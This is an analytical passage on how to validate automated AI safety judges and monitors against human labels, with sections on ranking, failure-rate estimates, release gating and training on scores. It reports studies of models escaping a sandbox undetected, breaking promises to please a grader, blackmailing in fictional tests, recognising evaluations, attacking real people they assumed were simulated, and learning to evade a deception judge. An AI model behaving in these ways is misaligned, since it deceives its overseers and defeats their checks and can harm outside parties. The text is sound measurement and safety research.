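Adjudicating only the disagreements between the metric and the panel doesn't show how accurate the better one is. A researcher who assumed that every agreed verdict was correct would calculate a sensitivity of 85% for the metric that shares some of people's errors, when its true sensitivity is 70%. To find the shared errors, adjudicators also have to check a random sample of the texts on which the metric and the panel agree.

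The adjudicators should not know which verdict came from the metric, or even which texts were in dispute. Otherwise they may defer to a system with a good reputation, or defend the panel if they belong to it. They also need an advantage over the original raters, such as more time, reference works or experimental results. If they only reread the same text, they add one more opinion and may repeat the same mistakes. Chandra and colleagues' review was not blind, but a physicist can check a calculation whoever produced it. A second opinion on whether a joke is degrading would need much stricter blinding.

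Adjudication works poorly for the faithfulness of a chain of thought, because no reader can check it directly. Planted cases are more useful, though a metric that outperforms people on them may be better only at detecting artificial failures. Later outcomes can test claims about natural cases if they are recorded without reference to the metric's verdicts or people's. For example, suppose a metric and a panel each read a model's reasoning and predict whether the model will cheat on its next tasks, and software then records whether it does. If the metric's predictions are more accurate, it is better at predicting cheating, but a claim that it is also better at recognising faithful reasoning would need a separate argument connecting the two.

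## Which uses a weak human standard can support

A metric can be useful for a particular job without being better than people. Developers use automated metrics to rank systems, to estimate how often a failure occurs, to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and to train models or choose among them. Noise, deficiency and contamination harm each use differently, so labels that are good enough for one can be unfit for another.

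Human raters may do their work well and still produce labels that don't suit a later use, because they were answering a different question. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) wanted pairs of responses in which people had preferred a safe one to an unsafe one, so that a model could learn from the contrast. They looked for these pairs in two popular collections of human labels. In PKU-SafeRLHF, raters had marked the safer of two responses, which may still be harmful. In HH-RLHF, raters had often rejected a response for being unhelpful, as when a chatbot refused to give out a politician's home address. An automated judge classed 82% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe. Kumar and colleagues kept only 12% of the 92,840 pairs.

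### Ranking systems

Random error does the least damage here, because it favours no system and averages out over enough texts, much as noise leaves an employer's choice of hiring test unchanged. Contamination is more dangerous, but only if the systems differ in whatever distracts the metric. Let $\Delta Q$ be the difference between two systems' averages on the target and $\Delta D$ their difference on the distraction. A metric with weights $a$ and $b$ will, on average, show this difference between them:

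$$\Delta A = a\,\Delta Q + b\,\Delta D$$

Suppose a metric for danger has a weight of 0.8 on danger and 0.2 on an alarming tone. System X is less dangerous than System Y by 0.1 standard deviations, but its tone is more alarming by 0.5. The difference in scores is −0.08 + 0.10 = 0.02, so X is wrongly ranked as more dangerous. Across individual texts, this metric has a correlation of 0.8 with the target, which most researchers would consider excellent. Grading more texts would make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

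Similarly, a deficient metric, such as one that grades only single replies, can still rank two systems correctly if the system that gives safer single replies is also safer in long conversations. If it isn't, the ranking holds only for single replies.

Monitoring records are especially risky as a basis for ranking. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses California's reports on self-driving cars, in which companies recorded their test mileage and each disengagement of the automated system. The reports were useful for following each company's tests, but companies chose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, so a low disengagement rate could mean a good system or easy roads. Crash counts also depend on how many cars a company has on the road. Similarly, a deployed AI model with more users, or with users who give it riskier work,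 can collect more flags from a monitor than another model even if it behaves better.

A developer can also influence a ranking by choosing the judge. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review of AI-generated measurements in economics, cites a replication of annotation tasks from 21 published studies in which rewording the prompt a few times could make virtually any hypothesis appear statistically significant. Someone who tries several judges and prompts on two rival models will probably find a combination that favours one of them, so the developer should choose the judge and its prompt before comparing the models.

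### Estimating how often a failure occurs

Random error can badly distort an estimate of a rare failure, because false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as in the lizard example.

Dell and Rambachan explain how a random sample of human labels can correct this, even when the judge's errors are systematic. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the judge flags text $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $h_i$ be the human label. The judge grades all $N$ texts, and people label a random $n$ of them. In the simplest case, the estimated failure rate is:

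$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (h_i - m_i)$$

Suppose a judge flags 12% of 100,000 texts. People label a random 1,000 and find 30 that the judge wrongly flagged and 10 that it wrongly cleared. The correction is (10 − 30) / 1,000, or −2 percentage points, so the estimate is 10%. Its standard error is about 0.63 points, compared with 0.95 points with the 1,000 human labels alone. Getting the same precision without the judge would take about 2,300 human labels.

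This method needs no assumptions about how the judge works. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. However, Dell and Rambachan take the definition behind the human labels as given at this stage. They use "ground truth" to mean the careful application of a stated definition, which may itself be a flawed version of the concept. Like the earlier correction of the harm rate, this method can only recover the rate that people would have reported if they had labelled every text. For this use, researchers can deal with noise and with the judge's own biases, but any deficiency or contamination in the human standard remains in the estimate.

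Sometimes a one-sided estimate is the best available. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to detect models cheating on its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, AISI describes its results as lower bounds. This is reasonable as long as false alarms are rarer than misses. Testing on examples found by hand could not show how often the monitor misses kinds of cheating that people also missed.

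An estimate also depends on which runs it includes. In another AISI test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out. It refused in 64% of runs, so its undetected escape rate across all runs was about 16%. The 45% rate better reflects what the model can do, and the 16% rate better reflects what it does when asked.

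### Gating a release

An evaluation can estimate a model's failure rate accurately and still miss many of the prompts that cause failures. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave two models 5,694 safety prompts and collected five responses to each, then 150 more. For one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that had produced at least one doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate but too few to identify all the dangerous prompts, because a prompt that produces an unsafe response 2% of the time has a 90% chance of producing none in five attempts.

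Testing each prompt more times also gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 safe responses at random would raise at least one false alarm on 14% of harmless prompts over 150 attempts. In the study, the judge flagged a failure on deeper testing for 16.0% of the prompts that had seemed safe for Qwen, compared with 3.8% for Gemma 3n E4B. The Gemma result suggests that random false alarms were rarer than one in 1,000, at least on Gemma's responses. Still, the judge had agreed with one of the researchers on only 80% of 200 responses, so people would need to check the newly found failures to know how many are real.

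A gate usually exists to keep dangerous models from being released, so missing a danger is normally worse than raising a false alarm. Agreement rates don't distinguish between these two errors. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether responses were harmful, and checked it on 200 responses that two of them labelled without seeing its judgments. It matched their final labels on 93% of the responses, more than any of the three other judges they tried.

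| | People: unsafe | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Judge: safe | 13 | 87 | 100 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge called an unsafe response safe. A judge that raised 13 false alarms and missed one unsafe response would have had the same 93% agreement but been much better for a gate.

The totals in the last column are equal because Kumar and colleagues chose 100 responses that the judge had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. From such a sample, one can estimate how often each verdict is wrong: 13% of the time for "safe" and 1% for "unsafe". One cannot read off what share of unsafe responses the judge would catch in use. It caught 99 of 112 in the sample, or 88%, but that figure depends on the even split. The next table shows what would happen if each verdict were wrong equally often on data with a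 different split:

| Responses the judge calls unsafe | Responses that are unsafe | Unsafe responses caught | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 88% | 93% |
| 10% | 22% | 46% | 88% |
| 1% | 14% | 7% | 87% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because a well-behaved model would produce fewer unsafe responses for the judge to miss, and fewer of the judge's "safe" verdicts would be wrong. We can't estimate how many fewer from this sample, because it mixes responses from three models, each before training and after two kinds of training. It also contains only 100 "safe" verdicts, so the 95% interval around the 13% runs from about 7% to 21%.

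This uncertainty affects the study's main comparison. The judge found that a new training method reduced harmful responses from 23.5% to 9.9%. Kumar and colleagues argue that the true improvement is, if anything, larger, because the older method produced more harmful responses for the judge to miss. That follows if the judge misses the same fraction of each method's harmful responses. If instead 13% of its "safe" verdicts are wrong for both methods, the rates become about 33% and 22%, and the improvement is smaller than reported. The new method has the lower rate in both cases, so the judge may be good enough to rank the two. But a developer with a release limit of 15% would pass the new model at 9.9% and block it at 22%.

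Deficiency is the hardest problem for a gate, because a model can pass despite having any danger that the human standard leaves out. Noise also matters if developers can try again. Suppose a model that should fail has a 20% chance of passing by luck. A developer who makes five superficial changes and retests after each one has a 67% chance of passing at least once, if the results are independent. Reviewers therefore need to know about every attempt, including failed ones.

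### Training and selecting on the score

When a developer uses a metric to choose outputs, any contamination in the metric becomes part of what the developer is selecting for. Take the two metrics from the earlier example, one with a weight of 0.3 on danger and 0.8 on an alarming tone, the other with a weight of 0.8 on danger alone. Imagine choosing the response with the lowest danger score out of 100. If everything is normally distributed, the chosen response will score about 2.5 standard deviations below average, and the weights determine where that reduction comes from:

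| | Reduction in danger | Reduction in alarming tone |
|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 0.75 standard deviations | 2.0 standard deviations |
| Metric 2 | 2.0 standard deviations | 0 |

Selecting by Metric 1 mostly favors calm writing. Random error only makes selection less efficient, although the winner's score will be too high and the developer should test it again. Training can do more harm than selecting once, because a model may learn to write new kinds of text for which the score no longer relates to danger as it did before.

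Using one judge for several purposes can also conceal its mistakes. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to choose the training pairs and to grade the trained models. If 13% of its "safe" verdicts were also wrong when it chose the pairs, about 1,400 of the 10,931 responses the models learned to prefer were harmful. The judge would then tend to approve similar responses in the final test.

In personnel psychology, Gottfredson defines a measure's susceptibility to compromise as the ease with which extended use can harm its original reliability or validity. Raters may become careless or lenient over time. Even an objectively scored test can deteriorate if examiners stop enforcing time limits or give more hints, or if candidates learn the questions in advance. The risk depends on both the measure and how an organisation uses it, and Gottfredson considers it greatest in performance appraisal.

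One reason is reactivity, a change in performance because people know someone is evaluating them. Supervisors may rate their staff frankly for a research project because nothing depends on the ratings. Once the ratings affect pay and promotion, supervisors and employees both have a reason to manipulate them. Gottfredson cites Bartlett's 1983 finding that scores on the same measure are sometimes uncorrelated when one set is gathered for research and the other for appraisal. In such a case, a validation study based on the research ratings would provide no information about the appraisal ratings.

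The equivalent in AI is to validate a judge on ordinary outputs and then reward a model for scoring highly with that judge. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so a model can learn to game the judge without any information about it, whereas a worker has to know about an appraisal to game it.

The human standard can deteriorate in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training on human feedback. After training, people with a few minutes per answer were more likely to approve the models' answers, including wrong ones, even though the answers were correct no more often. Validating the judge against a new panel would not have revealed the problem, because training the models had made human judgments of their answers less accurate.

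More recent models can also take their grader into account explicitly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

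| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe a released product. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model following its grader will do well on any alignment test whose preferred answer it can guess. A high score therefore can't distinguish such a model from one that shares its developers' aims.

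Anthropic ran into a more ordinary version of the problem when it trained models on cases like those in a test. The test in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional scenarios in which a model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. Training on similar scenarios with good behaviour reduced this to 15%. Adding explanations of why the behaviour was right reduced it to about 3%, and adding more data reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

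Training instead on a much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour on the test to a similar level. The resulting model also had the best overall audit score of the models compared. The test score alone would not have shown which kind of training had improved behaviour more widely. A developer who trains on a metric needs at least one other measure that is kept out of training, and has to check that it was kept out. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can accidentally train against a measure in many ways, and that evaluations can then be radically misleading.

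### Models that suspect a test

Reactivity can occur without training on the metric if a model recognises a test and behaves differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Counting only the cases where a model says it is being tested would understate how often models recognise tests. In earlier AISI tests described in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

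Suspicion matters only if it affects behaviour, and that effect is harder to measure. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its audits, and in 43% of transcripts a judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong contributor cheema objects that one can't tell from this figure whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. To find out, a researcher could run the same task with and without the clues that give the test away.

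A high rate of suspicion can greatly reduce the evidence in a good result. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test but suspects it is being tested in 96% of them. Only the other 40 runs show how it behaves without that suspicion. With no failures in 40 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7% at the usual 95% confidence level, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 runs. Those 40 runs may also be unrepresentative, since something kept the model from becoming suspicious in them.

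Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They recreated the situation from an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A gate should therefore count a failure in full and give less weight to a pass.

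A metric can also go out of date because models change. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. For example, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems of about six minutes, according to 凤凰网. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may have worked well on earlier models and still miss much of what Astra can do without writing it down.

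### What professional standards require

The testing professions have long expected evidence to match the use. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last revised by three American professional associations in 2014, define validity in terms of how people interpret scores for a proposed use, and call for a rationale and evidence for each use. If the evidence is a correlation with a criterion, researchers should report how suitable and technically sound the criterion is. If the evidence depends on expert raters, researchers should report how they chose and instructed the raters, the raters' qualifications, whether they worked independently and how well they agreed. Many validation studies of AI judges report only the agreement.

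SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) advise researchers to choose criteria because they are relevant, reliable and free from contamination, rather than because they are available. A criterion doesn't have to cover every aspect of the work, but researchers should have a clear reason for their choice.

In one recent proposal for AI, Lin and colleagues suggest an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions that connect the data to a claim. Before using incident reports to compare two systems, for instance, a company would specify the ability being compared, how much opportunity each system had to fail, the conditions of use and who recorded the failures. This closely resembles the requirement in the *Standards* for a rationale for each use, but puts more emphasis on differences in opportunity to fail, which are rarely a problem when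 every applicant takes the same test.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates 19 studies of dangerous AI properties, such as deception and self-preservation. It uses a framework from Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) for judging whether an evaluation measures the intended property, covers the whole property, and produces results that hold in real use. Three of the researchers rated the studies independently and settled differences by majority vote. No study earned a high rating for how well its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible experiment on the most dangerous properties could earn one.

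The framework is good at exposing gaps, but its ratings are also human judgments. Its ratings of whether models are aware of their own situation ranged from "highly implausible" under strict scoring to "weakly plausible" under generous scoring. That assessment covered models up to mid-2025, and the later results on test recognition have made it out of date.

Dell and Rambachan offer more precise statistics than Lin and colleagues or Salaudeen and colleagues, but for a narrower purpose. Their correction can guarantee a good estimate of what a panel would say, but they leave theory and expertise to establish whether the panel is applying the right definition. A developer could combine the three approaches by using Lin and colleagues' contract to state the claim, Salaudeen and colleagues' questions to look for gaps, and a random sample to correct the judge.

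Unlike an employer with an applicant, a developer can retrain a model thousands of times until its test score improves. Developers therefore have to go beyond the hiring standards by rechecking earlier evidence after training.

### Demands by use

The table lists what a developer should have before relying on a metric for each purpose. Baselines that ignore the content are rules such as counting marked tokens.

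| Demand | Ranking systems | Estimating a failure rate | Gating a release | Training or selecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target stated first | Yes, before seeing the ranking | Yes, with the set of texts it applies to | Yes, with the cost of each kind of error | Yes, before training starts |
| Panel named | Yes | Yes, because the estimate is of this panel's verdicts | Yes, with evidence of its expertise | Yes, because the model may learn its preferences |
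| Reliability | Enough to detect the gap between systems | Enough for the precision required | High for dangerous cases in particular | Moderate, if errors are random |
| Known omissions | Check whether systems differ on them | State them with the estimate | Test each one separately | Watch for failures moving there |
| Shared distractions tested | Essential if systems differ in style | Needed before calling the result a rate of real harm | Essential if they could hide danger | Essential, before and after |
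| Baselines that ignore the content | Should not reproduce the ranking | Less important with a random human sample | Should miss dangers that the metric catches | Essential, because a model can learn the shortcut |
| Evidence not based on human labels | Useful, and essential if one system is more persuasive | Needed before calling the result a rate of real harm | Essential | Essential, and kept out of training |
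| Revalidation after optimisation | If a developer has tuned a system to the metric | For each new model | For each version up for release | Repeatedly during training |

### A hypothetical deception judge

Suppose a developer builds a judge that reads a model's reasoning and final message and decides whether the model deceived the user. Two researchers label 200 transcripts with a kappa of 0.75, and the judge agrees with their final labels for 90% of the transcripts.

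The developer first has to define deception, and a reasonable definition is telling a user something the model has reason to believe is false, in order to mislead them. An honest mistake doesn't count, but it can look like deception to someone reading a transcript. A useful baseline is therefore a rule that ignores the reasoning and flags every false statement. If the rule agrees with the researchers on 85% of the transcripts, the judge's 90% agreement is much less impressive than it seemed.

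A pair of constructed tests can separate lies from mistakes. In both, a product has failed a safety check, and the model has an incentive to tell a customer that it passed. The model's files correctly report the failure in the first test but wrongly report a pass in the second. If the model says "passed" both times, it makes a false statement in each test, but it had reason to know the statement was false only in the first. A judge that flags both statements about equally often is detecting falsehood and would be a poor measure of deception.

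If the judge does distinguish lies from honest mistakes, it could help rank two models on deception when both make honest mistakes about equally often. If one makes many more, the judge's remaining tendency to confuse mistakes with lies could reverse the ranking. The developer could also use the judge to estimate a rate of deception, after correcting the estimate with a random sample of human labels. The estimate would cover only deception that these researchers can recognise in a transcript.

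A release decision requires stronger evidence, because even if the judge catches all of 60 planted lies, it could still be missing about 5% of similar lies, and perhaps many more of a kind that nobody planted. The developer could reasonably delay a release over problems that the judge flags and people confirm, but shouldn't approve one just because the judge flags nothing.

Training a model to avoid the judge's flags is the riskiest use, because the model could learn to lie in ways the judge misses instead of learning to stop lying. The developer should keep the paired tests out of training and run new versions of them afterwards. In the first test, software can compare the model's statement with its files. If the judge's flags have almost disappeared but the model still tells customers that the failed product passed, the training has taught it to avoid detection by the judge.
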